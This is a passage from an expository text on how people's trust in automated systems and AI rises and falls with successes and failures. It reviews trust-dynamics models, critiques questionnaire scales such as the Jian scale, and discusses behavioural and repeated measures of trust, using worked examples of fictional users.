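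The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers told participants that it was imperfect but not how often it erred. Participants answered once before seeing the recommendation, so the researchers knew how each would have done alone. The table gives the average change in trust for the six combinations that occurred often enough to analyze.

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust (points) |
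|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. Lee and Moray had seen a similar imbalance, and so had Manzey and colleagues in a 2012 study where participants experienced one or two failures among 20 successes. Failures might have mattered more in those studies because they were rare. But Yang and colleagues also found the imbalance with an aid that failed in 12 of 40 trials for one group, and the size of the changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

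A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it even when a person gives both equal weight, though researchers often describe this imbalance as a bias. Suppose someone has seen an aid succeed eight times and fail twice, and her trust equals the proportion of successes, 80%. One more success would raise it to 9 out of 11, or 82%, while one more failure would lower it to 8 out of 11, or 73%. The failure changes her trust four times as much because she was already expecting a success. To show that people give failures extra weight, researchers need a model that separates the weight of an event from how unexpected it was.

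There is more direct evidence for a different bias, which Yang and colleagues call outcome bias. When participants had the right answer and the aid gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong picture and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. The researchers find it disconcerting that people partly forgive an error that does no harm. But they could not assign participants to these two situations, because the participants chose whether to switch. Those who gave up a right answer were probably less sure of it to begin with, and this might also have affected how they rated the aid.

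Correct advice raised trust more when the participant needed it. When it led to a correct final answer, it raised trust by 1.9 points if her first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 points if it had been right. An expert may therefore gain trust in a good tool more slowly than a beginner, because she has fewer mistakes for it to correct. The experiment did not compare experts with beginners, so this is only a guess from the pattern.

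After the last trial, average trust was 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Yang and colleagues conclude that reliability affects final trust through the number of failures people experience. As a rough illustration, if each success added 1.5 points and each failure removed 4.5, then over 40 trials trust would fall by 12 points with the 70% aid and rise by 36 with the 90% aid. The actual difference between those two groups was 25 points, about half the 48 that this calculation implies. The steps also can't stay fixed indefinitely, because enough successes would push trust past the maximum of 100.

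### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which trust changes in smaller steps as a person gains experience with a machine. They wanted the model to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: trust at any moment depends on trust the moment before, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as a person keeps using the same machine.

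Their model treats a person's trust after each task as following a Beta distribution. This is a family of probability curves over the range from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, fix the shape of the curve. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The two amounts can differ from each other and from person to person. Four numbers therefore describe a person completely in this model: her starting *a*, her starting *b*, the amount a success adds and the amount a failure adds.

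Suppose Ben and Carla both start with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, so each has a trust of 4/6, or 0.67. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*. Ben sees ten successes, which bring his trust to 14/16, or 0.88. Then the machine fails, and his trust drops to 14/19, or 0.74. Carla sees the failure first, and her trust falls to 4/9, or 0.44. Ten successes then raise it to 14/19, or 0.74, the same as Ben's.

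The failure lowers Carla's trust by 0.22 and Ben's by only 0.14, because Ben has already seen ten successes. Carla's trust returns to its starting level after six successes, but Ben would need 21 to return to 0.88. When trust is high, a success adds very little because the person expected it.

The model also predicts where trust will settle. If a machine succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust approaches

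*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

where *s* is the weight of a success and *f* the weight of a failure. When the weights are equal, this is simply *r*, and the person ends up with a trust equal to the machine's reliability. With Ben and Carla's weights, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time would settle at 0.75, and trust in one that succeeds 70% of the time would settle at 0.44. More experience would not correct this. If the numbers stand for the success rate a person expects, then people who give failures extra weight will always distrust a machine somewhat, however long they use it. A rating on a trust scale may not stand for an expected success rate, however, so the gap could partly be a matter of how people use the scale.

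Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people in an earlier experiment. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector helped them find threats and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, over about an hour in total. For most of them, the weight of a failure was larger than the weight of a success. This is better evidence of a real bias than the raw drops in trust, because the model already accounts for failures being less expected.

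The Beta model's predictions missed the actual ratings by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of Lee and Moray's time series model missed by 0.10, and a third model by 0.14. Guo and Yang had altered these other two models to use only the machine's record of successes and failures, so they may predict better with the information they were designed to use. The Beta model also used some of each person's actual ratings, those from the first ten trials and then one in every ten, and its errors grew when it received ratings less often.

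The starting values of *a* and *b* describe what a person expects before using the machine. In the drone data, *a* was larger than *b* on average, so people generally began with a favorable view. A written description can have the same effect. Lee and See report that Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray gave operators an account of what the automation was for and found that faith in it mattered early on, while dependability and predictability became important later. Muir had predicted the opposite order, which Rempel and colleagues described for close relationships.

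Trust may have settled in the drone experiment partly because the detector's reliability stayed constant, which gave people little reason to keep revising their trust. Lee and Moray's volunteers had run their plant for at least 25 trials without a pump fault, but their trust still dropped steeply at the first fault. An hour with a simulated drone or three days with a simulated plant can't show whether trust stays settled over months of work in which the machine, the task and the user's skill all change.

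### When the order of events matters

Ben and Carla finish with the same trust because the model only adds up successes and failures, so the 11 events would give 0.74 in any order. Order probably affects real people's trust, though the evidence is mixed.

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people work with a robot that had more and less autonomous modes, and made it less reliable at certain points. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. In a follow-up the next year, the group found that people behaved differently after an early drop than after one in the middle or near the end of a run. Early drops also lowered trust during the run, but questionnaires filled in afterwards did not show this loss.

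The Beta model roughly predicts the hidden loss. Carla's trust falls to 0.44, but someone who asked her only at the end would record 0.74 and miss the dip. The difference in behavior is harder to explain with a model that uses only totals. Hoffman and colleagues go further and hold that early evidence of unreliability, such as a high rate of false alarms, can make it hard to develop trust later. They give no figures, so it is unclear how large or lasting this effect is. If they are right, Carla should end below Ben.

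The model's second problem is that it leaves out the inertia of trust. In Lee's experiments, a fault affected trust over several trials, but the Beta model applies the whole effect of a failure at once, and its estimate of trust starts to rise again with the next success. Someone using the model just after a fault might therefore conclude that an operator's trust was recovering when it was still falling.

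The most serious problem arises when the machine changes. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume its ability is constant. Suppose Carla starts using another machine, again from *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, and it succeeds 200 times without a failure. Her trust is then 204/206, or 0.99. An update breaks the machine, and it fails ten times in a row. In the model, her trust falls only to 204/236, or 0.86. It is hard to believe that anyone would still trust the machine that much after ten straight failures, and a person who did would be dangerously slow to notice the fault. Someone who knows that a machine has changed has good reason to discount much of its old record, but the model gives an old success the same weight as a recent one.

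The model also gives every failure the same weight, so it can't represent differences between them. Yang and colleagues found that a failure reduces trust more when it leads to a wrong final answer. According to Hoffman and colleagues, people also lose less trust when they get an explanation of the machine's false alarms. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) point out that researchers have widely studied single robot failures, but a robot can also fail repeatedly during one job. Their study looks at how the type and sequence of failures affect what users think of the robot.

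### How reliance affects what people see

So far, Ben and Carla have seen everything the machine did. In practice, what a person learns about a machine often depends on whether she is using it. Her trust affects how much she relies on the machine, and so what she sees it do, which in turn affects her trust. Because of this feedback loop, the order of events can affect her trust even if she gives early and late failures equal weight.

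Gao and Lee's model describes the loop step by step. An operator has one belief about the automation's capability and another about her own. At each step, her trust moves part of the way toward the first belief, and her self-confidence moves part of the way toward the second. If her trust exceeds her self-confidence by more than a threshold, she uses the automation. If her self-confidence exceeds her trust by more than the same threshold, she works by hand. Otherwise, she carries on with whatever she was already doing.

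Suppose Carla's self-confidence stays at 0.65 and her threshold is 0.2. If the machine is running automatically, she will leave it on until her trust falls below 0.45. Once she has taken over, she will not switch back until her trust rises above 0.85. Between those levels, whether she relies on the machine or works by hand depends on what happened earlier. Two people with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore behave in opposite ways. Someone's trust can also fall a long way without visibly changing what they do, until one more small disappointment makes them switch the machine off.

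Gao and Lee took the threshold from decision field theory, a psychological model of how people reach decisions over time. The threshold lets their model reproduce a pattern in an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. The participants completed 38 four-minute trials over three days, with faults in either the automatic or the manual control. They could switch modes at any time, but tended to use only one in each trial. With the threshold at zero, Gao and Lee's simulated operators kept switching between modes, and the model accounted for only 6% of the variance in one condition. At 0.7, the operators never reversed their first decision, and the model accounted for 4%. At 0.27, it accounted for 79%.

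Gao and Lee chose that value, and several others in the model, partly to fit the same data. The 79% therefore doesn't show how well the model would predict a new experiment, and they say that a good fit is not a sufficient test. The failure of the two extreme thresholds is more informative, because it suggests that people resist switching but can still change their minds.

The model also distinguishes machines whose performance people can see at any time from those whose performance they can see only during use. An air traffic controller can watch how the radar performs even when she doesn't accept what it shows, but someone who sorts her copies by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's automatic sorter. Hoffman and colleagues drew on this distinction when they wrote that threshold effects can undermine the calibration of trust, as can the fact that what people learn about a machine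 depends on their relying on it.

If Carla's machine is like the photocopier's sorter, the early failure lowers her trust to 0.44, just below the point at which she takes over, so she works by hand and never sees the ten successes. Ben has the same self-confidence and threshold, and his machine has the same record, but his trust never falls below 0.67. He therefore leaves the machine on, sees all ten successes, and still trusts it at 0.74 after the failure. Even if Carla could watch the ten successes on a display, her trust would rise only to 0.74, short of the 0.85 she needs to switch back. This example combines two models that their makers tested separately, but it shows how an early failure can do lasting harm even if people are not especially sensitive to first impressions.

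Gao and Lee simulated a similar case, in which automation outperformed manual control, then developed faults, and then recovered. The simulated operators returned to it sooner when they could observe its performance without using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why earlier studies conflict. Lee and Moray's operators never fully regained their trust in a repaired pump, while operators in two other studies went back to recovered automation without delay. The explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways, and a simulation can't show which difference was responsible.

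The loop can also keep people trusting a machine after it has become unreliable. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators used the automation they trusted, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. In Lee's fourth experiment, people checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Dividing attention this way is sensible, but it makes people least likely to notice a fault in the machine they trust most. The unnoticed failure of the Royal Majesty's satellite receiver fits this pattern.

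Wrongly rejecting a machine and wrongly trusting one are hard to correct for different reasons. A person who has rejected a machine may get no further evidence about it, so it could help to show her how it would have performed while it was switched off. A person who wrongly trusts a machine may have the evidence in front of her and not look, so she needs something that makes her check, such as an alarm when two instruments disagree.

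People may also form an opinion of the machine from their own behavior. In a regression analysis, Desai and colleagues found that people's trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Someone who has taken over several times may conclude that the robot is bad, even if she took over needlessly. But people who already distrusted the robot would also take over more often, and a regression on such data can't show whether the distrust or the takeovers came first.

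### People who do not fit the average

People who use the same machine can differ widely in how much they trust it, and an average doesn't show this. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the group with the least reliable aid finished with an average trust of 57 and a standard deviation of 26 points. After 40 trials with an aid that was right equally often for all of them, some of these people must have trusted it a good deal and others very little.

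Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types. The most common were the "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the drones' successes and failures and then settled, much as the model predicts. The "oscillators" had trust that went up and down considerably throughout the session. The "disbelievers" had low trust from beginning to end, and four people reported very low trust on nearly every trial, whatever the drones did.

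These types may not be lasting features of people. Guo and Yang grouped participants by their average trust and by how badly the model had predicted their ratings, so an oscillator is largely someone whose ratings the model predicted badly. Some oscillators may have been reacting to things the model leaves out, such as whether a missed threat had any consequences for them, and others may have used the rating scale carelessly. Participants also took part in only one session, and someone who distrusted the drones then might have rated them like everyone else on another day or with a different task.

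Some evidence suggests that part of the difference in people's trust exists before they use the machine. Before their memory experiment, Yang and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust machines. People who scored one point higher out of 100 trusted the aid about half a point more after the last trial. But their scores did not significantly affect how much their trust changed after a success or a failure. These results suggest that trusting and suspicious people respond to events in much the same way, and that 40 trials are not enough to erase the difference between them.

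## What does a single trust questionnaire miss?

Volunteers in the experiments with picture aids and simulated drones rated their trust after every trial. Researchers studying trust in AI rarely measure it so often. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. According to *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023), researchers mostly give the questionnaire only once. They then treat the score as the person's trust in the machine.

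### How two trust scales work

The most widely used trust scale dates from 2000. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury sorted words that people connect with trust into clusters and derived 12 statements from the clusters. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust and the other seven express trust.

Suppose Dina, a hospital pharmacist, uses a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations. It handles common drugs well, but twice this year it missed a reaction involving a drug she rarely dispenses. The table paraphrases the statements and shows how she might answer.

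| Statement | Dina's rating | Rating used in a single score |
|---|---|---|
| The program deceives people. | 2 | 6 |
| It acts in an underhanded way. | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of what it intends, does or produces. | 6 | 2 |
| I am wary of it. | 6 | 2 |
| What it does will cause harm. | 5 | 3 |
| I have confidence in it. | 5 | 5 |
| It provides security. | 5 | 5 |
| It has integrity. | 4 | 4 |
| I find it dependable. | 5 | 5 |
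| I find it reliable. | 5 | 5 |
| I can trust it. | 4 | 4 |
| I know it well. | 7 | 7 |

To score the scale, some researchers reverse the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 ratings. Dina's ratings then add up to 55, which gives a trust score of 4.6. Others leave the ratings as they are and average the trust and distrust ratings separately, which gives Dina 5.0 for trust and 4.0 for distrust.

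Some of the statements are odd measures of trust. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a guide to evaluating AI systems that explain themselves, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) object that nobody has said what it would mean for a machine to act with integrity. They also see little use in asking about familiarity, since researchers already know how much experience their participants have. Dina knows the program well partly because she knows its faults, yet her answer of 7 for familiarity makes her trust score half a point higher than an answer of 1 would.

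The original paper also supports the scale less well than the scale's popularity suggests. Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University found that the paper met only 6 of their 13 criteria. It doesn't define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. It describes tests of single words, but the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

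Hoffman and his co-authors compiled a shorter scale for explainable AI, mostly from items in older scales. Respondents rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements cover confidence in the tool, how predictable, reliable and fast it is, whether it feels safe to rely on, whether it performs better than a human novice, and whether the respondent likes using it for decisions. The only negative statement, "I am wary of the tool", comes from the Jian scale. The later version, in *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), gives no rule for combining the ratings, so researchers have to notice that the wariness rating needs reversing.

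In 2018 the group inferred that their scale was reliable because most of its items overlap with the Jian scale, which they said had been empirically shown to be highly reliable. The database reviewers found no reliability test in the original Jian paper. Later studies have tested the Jian scale's reliability, but their results are only indirect evidence about the group's scale, which has different wording and a different response format.

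### An objection that covers Hoffman's own scale

Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the available trust scales in 2018 and wrote that they all treat trust as "a static quality or target state" rather than as a process. Researchers using these scales measure trust after participants have finished their tasks. Five years later, Hoffman and colleagues repeated the criticism and said it also applied to their own scale.

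A single trust questionnaire misses how trust changes over time. Researchers could address this by giving the same scale several times, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend, but repetition would not fix statements that are too general. "I can trust the system" mentions no task, conditions or reasons, so the respondent has to give one number for what Hoffman calls a family of relations.

A single trust score leaves out at least four kinds of information: how trust reached its final level, how it differs between tasks, whether the person also distrusts the machine, and whether the trust is justified. Repeating the questionnaire shows how trust changed over time, but doesn't provide the other three.

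### The history behind a score

Ben and Carla finished with the same trust after seeing the same events in a different order, so a questionnaire at the end would not have told them apart. Hoffman and colleagues describe a user whose trust changes several times. The user starts out skeptical of an image classifier, then receives a good explanation and comes to trust it with good reason. When the classifier makes a mistake that no human would make, the user becomes skeptical of everything it produces. After more explanations and some exploring, the user arrives at appropriate trust. A questionnaire given at this point would record a satisfied user. The researchers would not learn that one strange error had nearly made the user give up on the classifier, or which explanation had restored the user's trust, although such studies are usually run to find out which explanations work.

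A questionnaire given late may miss most of the change in trust. Hoffman and colleagues mention research with their measures suggesting that people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable idea of how an AI system works and begin to trust it. If so, participants who fill in a scale after 50 cases are reporting on trust that took shape much earlier.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* that stopping people to rate the Jian scale's 12 statements interrupts their work and may change how they deal with the AI. Researchers therefore typically give the scale only at the end of a task or block of trials.

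### One number for many tasks

Dina would give the program a 6 for dependability with common drugs and a 2 with rare ones. The scale allows only one rating for dependability, so her answer depends on how she combines the two, even though her trust stays the same. If 95% of her prescriptions involve common drugs and she weights her answer accordingly, she will say 5.8, which rounds to 6. If she gives both kinds equal weight, she will say 4. If she thinks mainly of the drugs that could kill someone, she will say 2.

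If a pharmacist's answer fell from 6 to 4, a researcher could not tell whether she had lost trust in the program or just happened to fill a rare prescription that morning. A hospital manager who saw the 6 would not learn that she checks every rare drug by hand, which is the most useful thing to know about how she works with the program.

Hoffman and colleagues believe that trusting a system for some tasks and mistrusting it for others is "undoubtedly the norm" in complex work. A single answer about trust in the system would miss this, and the problem is probably worse with general-purpose chatbots. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who has good reason to trust a chatbot to write poems but to distrust the scientific references it supplies.

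### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

Eli joined the pharmacy last week and has hardly used the program. He has nothing against it, so he rates all five distrust statements 1. He also has little reason to trust it, so he rates six of the trust statements 3 and the one about familiarity 2. With the distrust ratings reversed, his total is also 55, so his single score is 4.6, the same as Dina's. When trust and distrust are scored separately, Eli has 2.9 for trust and 1.0 for distrust, while Dina has 5.0 and 4.0. Eli needs more experience with the program, but Dina needs it to handle rare drugs better.

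Scoring trust and distrust separately makes sense only if distrust is more than low trust. Jian and colleagues found correlations of −0.95 and −0.96 between ratings of the two, close to the −1 of perfect opposites, so they treated them as opposite ends of one continuum. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had argued in the 1970s that they differ in kind, since trust is calm while distrust carries strong negative emotion. Later writers added that people can hold mixed attitudes, like smokers who both enjoy cigarettes and want to quit. Scharowski and Perrig also report that Schoorman, Mayer and Davis saw little value in treating opposites as separate things, and complained that researchers who claimed to study distrust had merely reversed measures of trust.

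Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test of the Jian scale with AI. They showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and badly in the other. The bad chatbot answered, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Participants filled in the scale after each video.

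| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The researchers used factor analysis, which infers from the pattern of answers how many different things a questionnaire measures. A model with a single factor fitted badly, scoring 0.157 on a common measure of misfit that should be below 0.06. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.103, which is still too high, although it met the other two standards the researchers used. They strongly advise against adding all 12 ratings into one score.

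Average trust and distrust changed by almost the same amount in opposite directions, which makes them look more like two ends of one scale than the factor analysis suggests. Trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, trust was 2.04 points lower and distrust 2.05 points higher. If trust and distrust were separate, one might expect some event to change one much more than the other. But the videos showed AI that was either entirely good or entirely bad, which gave viewers little reason to feel both at once. A video of a chatbot that wrote a good poem and then made up its references would have been a better test.

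The second factor might also come from the wording. Scharowski and Perrig explain that people who answer carelessly often settle into a pattern after the first few statements and miss that some are negative. According to a 1985 study they cite, a false second factor can appear when just 10% of respondents are careless. Someone who circles 6 for every statement gives the same answers as someone with strong reasons for both trust and distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in the Jian scale and could not rule out this explanation. In their first analysis, the statement about being wary, which Hoffman and colleagues chose to represent the negative side of trust, belonged partly to both factors.

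Much of the disagreement may disappear if each question is about a specific task. The chatbot user trusts the poems and distrusts the references, so asking about both together produces a mixed answer. Dina could also give consistent answers if she were asked about common and rare drugs separately. Any disagreement left would be real ambivalence about a single task, and the studies of the Jian scale don't show how common this is. Until someone finds out, reporting two scores is safer, because readers can combine them later but can't recover Dina's 5.0 and 4.0 from a published 4.6.

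### Leaning toward "yes"

A trust scale can also distort the answers it collects. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the Jian scale skews ratings upward. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered.

The uneven number of positive and negative statements could contribute to such a bias. Someone who agrees completely with all 12 statements, even though some contradict others, gets a single score of 4.5, which is above the midpoint of 4. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will therefore seem slightly trusting. A bias that affects everyone equally does little harm when researchers compare two groups, but it matters more when they take Dina's 4.6 to mean that she trusts the program more than she distrusts it.

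Many researchers change a questionnaire's wording, for example by replacing "the system" with "the AI". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI use an altered questionnaire, and they say that researchers rarely check the altered version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which reviews how researchers have used the Jian scale, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure.

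### When a higher score is worse

Studies of explainable AI often count an explanation as a success if people report more trust after seeing it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) argues that this increase means nothing unless the researchers know how trustworthy the system is, since a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust.

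One of the eight statements in Hoffman's scale, for example, is that the tool is very reliable and that the user can count on it "to be correct all the time". A user must agree strongly with this to get the highest possible score, even though it is false for any tool that makes mistakes. A user who learns where the tool fails should agree less than before, so her score will fall as her understanding improves.

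*To Trust or Not to Trust* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues, 2024) compares three imaginary users of a system that is right in 50 of 100 cases. The first trusts only the 50 correct answers, the second trusts all 100, and the third trusts none. The second user trusts the system most, but the first has the best judgment. A fourth user who trusted only the 50 wrong answers would trust the system as much as the first does.

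Poor judgment about when to trust a system is harder to detect when the system is accurate. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues repeated the exercise with a program that had classified 757 images of blood cells correctly and 52 incorrectly. A user who trusted every answer would score 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that takes correctness into account. The measure is designed to detect indiscriminate trust, but the program made too few errors for such trust to lower the score much. Dina's program poses a similar problem because it fails mainly on prescriptions that seldom come in.

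### What people say and what they do

Miller distinguishes the trust people report from the trust they show by choosing to rely on a machine. He cites experiments in which people got to know a machine and then decided whether to use its answers or solve the problems themselves. Their trust ratings did not match their choices.

That doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because what Miller calls demonstrated trust is reliance, which has causes other than trust. When a score doesn't match someone's behavior, the score alone can't show whether the scale is poor, the person misjudged her own attitude, or something other than trust determined what she did.

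The best recent evidence that the Jian scale has predictive value is about what people intend to do. In their first two studies, McGrath and colleagues had 540 people read short stories about AI systems, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Participants then filled in the Jian scale and said whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in their intentions. In the first study, trust was the only significant predictor in the full models, which also included age, education, general readiness to trust and how well the system in the story performed.

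This probably overstates how well the scale would predict behavior. People answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about a story in which they had nothing at stake. Someone who has just said she has confidence in an assistant will want to seem consistent when asked on the next page whether she would take its advice. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions, and they call for studies of actual behavior.

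### What trust scales are good for

Scales cost little, and a researcher can give one to 1,500 people in an afternoon, which is impossible with interviews like those with the weather forecasters. Watching what people do can't replace a scale, because it measures reliance rather than trust. Scores on the Jian scale also vary with how well a system performs, as they should. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, average scores for systems that performed well and badly differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, a very large difference.

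A shared scale also lets researchers compare their results. Without one, they invent their own questions. In their review *Measurement of trust in automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) call this habit troubling among newcomers. They also found 30 different scales, which makes comparison harder than it should be.

Defenders of scales often point to internal consistency, the degree to which people who give high ratings on one item also give high ratings on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r* between them, it is

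alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 or 0.95 for the Jian scale in all four of their studies. They concluded that its items measure a similar thing, even though their analysis found two factors. But alpha also rises with the number of items. A 12-item questionnaire could have six items about trust and six about height. If items on the same subject have a correlation of 0.8 and items on different subjects have none, the average correlation is 0.36 and alpha is 0.87, which most researchers would call good. A high alpha therefore can't show that a scale measures only one thing.

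Alpha also doesn't resolve Hoffman's objection, because researchers calculate it from answers given in one sitting, which don't show how trust developed before or will change afterwards. If Dina averages her trust across common and rare drugs when she responds to each statement, her answers will be very consistent but won't show the difference between the drugs. Consistency also doesn't depend on whether trust is justified. People who all trusted a useless machine, to varying degrees, could produce an excellent alpha.

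Choosing items for consistency can remove some of what Hoffman wants to measure. McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version of the Jian scale for studies that need frequent readings. They picked items largely by how well answers to each agreed with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions. The three items cover confidence, reliability and trust, with a combined alpha of 0.97. The short version detects differences between good and bad systems and takes seconds to fill in. Dina would score 4.7 on it and Eli 3.0, whereas the single score from all 12 items does not distinguish them. But the short version has no negative statement, so Dina could not use it to report that she is wary of the program.

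Measuring trust once is enough when the question concerns a single moment. A hospital about to introduce Dina's program might want to know whether its pharmacists are willing to try it after a demonstration, or which of two demonstrations makes a better first impression. The pharmacists have not used the program yet, and the hospital is not asking whether their trust is justified. Hoffman's scale would be a poor choice here because it assumes respondents have already used the system a good deal.

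## How can trust be measured while it is changing?

Once Dina's hospital has installed its program, the pharmacists' trust will change as they see the program succeed and fail. In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues suggest a schedule for tracking such changes. Researchers would ask a few items from the trust scale after single cases or blocks of cases, or just after an explanation from the system. They would give the full scale partway through and again at the end. The short checks would show how people maintain their trust and whether it is becoming more appropriate. Hoffman and colleagues also want researchers to combine several kinds of measure, but they acknowledge that each extra measure burdens participants, and they leave open how often to ask.

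Kohn and colleagues found 30 measures of trust, including questionnaires, behavior and bodily signals. Different measures of the same person often disagree, so researchers can't choose one just for convenience.

### Short questions

The quickest measure is a single question about how much a person trusts the system. It takes seconds to answer, so researchers can ask it dozens of times in a session and plot the answers as a curve. Kohn and colleagues favor frequent measurements like these and cite a proposal to use the area under the curve, which reflects trust over the whole session. If one person's trust stays at 70 while another's is 40 for half the session and 70 for the rest, including the end, both would give a final rating of 70, but their averages would be 70 and 55. The area doesn't show when trust dipped, so researchers still need to look at the curve.

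It is unclear how much accuracy researchers lose by measuring trust with a single question. Kohn and colleagues say that nobody has thoroughly compared one- or two-item trust measures with longer scales. They take some encouragement from research on mental workload, where one question did as well as a standard six-item questionnaire.

When people rate their trust after every fifth case, it is also unclear which of the five cases caused a change. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) recommends letting people change their rating whenever they like. If a robot behaves erratically but then completes its task, a rating at the end reflects both events, while an immediate rating can be matched to the erratic behavior. However, if a person enters nothing for ten minutes, researchers can't tell from the silence whether the person's trust is steady or the person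 is too busy to answer, and people are often busiest when a machine is failing.

Desai and colleagues used an even simpler method, in which people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. This hardly interrupts them. But it doesn't record the size of a change, so three slight rises and one collapse would look like a net gain.

### What people do

Software can record in each case whether a person accepts the machine's advice, checks it, overrides it or takes over, without asking the person anything. These records measure reliance directly but trust only indirectly.

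The easiest sign of trust to count is how often people accept a machine's advice. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object that software researchers often equate trust in a coding assistant with how likely someone is to accept what it writes. A simple count also includes cases where the advice matched what the person already thought. Researchers can exclude these cases by having participants answer once before they see the advice, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiment, and then counting only switches to the machine's answer.

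Checking usually suggests doubt, but how often people check also depends on how much time or effort it takes. In one experiment that Kohn and colleagues describe, each check took participants 30 seconds. They also cite evidence that people with too little to do may check routinely. Taking over is a stronger sign of distrust, but it often comes late because people resist switching to manual control. Researchers can measure trust more finely by letting people choose how much work to hand over. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a study in which participants decided how many road images to give to an automatic pothole inspector.

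Speed is harder to interpret because researchers treat both quick acceptance of advice and slow reactions to alarms as signs of trust. They take a slow reaction to mean that the person trusted the machine enough to stop paying attention, but Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for this measure. Workload and risk complicate all of these records, since busy people tend to go along with a machine and people facing high risks tend to rely on themselves.

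Researchers can also lose information about timing when they summarize behavior. Someone who accepted four of five recommendations has an acceptance rate of 0.8, whichever one she refused. But her reliance may be growing if she refused the first, or may be starting to fall if she refused the last.

Trust ratings and behavior agree poorly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted a machine more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast with reliability as dependence did.

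Trust ratings and reliance can be weakly correlated across people but closely related within each person, and the relation within each person matters more for tracking change. Suppose Fay rates her trust in a machine at 80 and accepts 50% of its advice, while Gus rates his at 50 and accepts 80%. After the machine makes a run of errors, Fay's rating falls to 60 and her acceptance to 30%, while Gus's rating falls to 30 and his acceptance to 60%. Fay trusts the machine more than Gus does at both times but relies on it less, even though trust and reliance fell together by 20 points in each of them. To find out whether ratings and behavior change together, researchers have to measure both repeatedly in the same people.

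### Predictions and explanations

In a prediction task, the user predicts what the system will do with a new case before she sees its answer. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends also asking how confident she is and why she expects that result. Her predictions show whether she knows where the system fails. Researchers have to choose the test cases carefully, because a user who has only predicted easy cases may know nothing about the hard ones.

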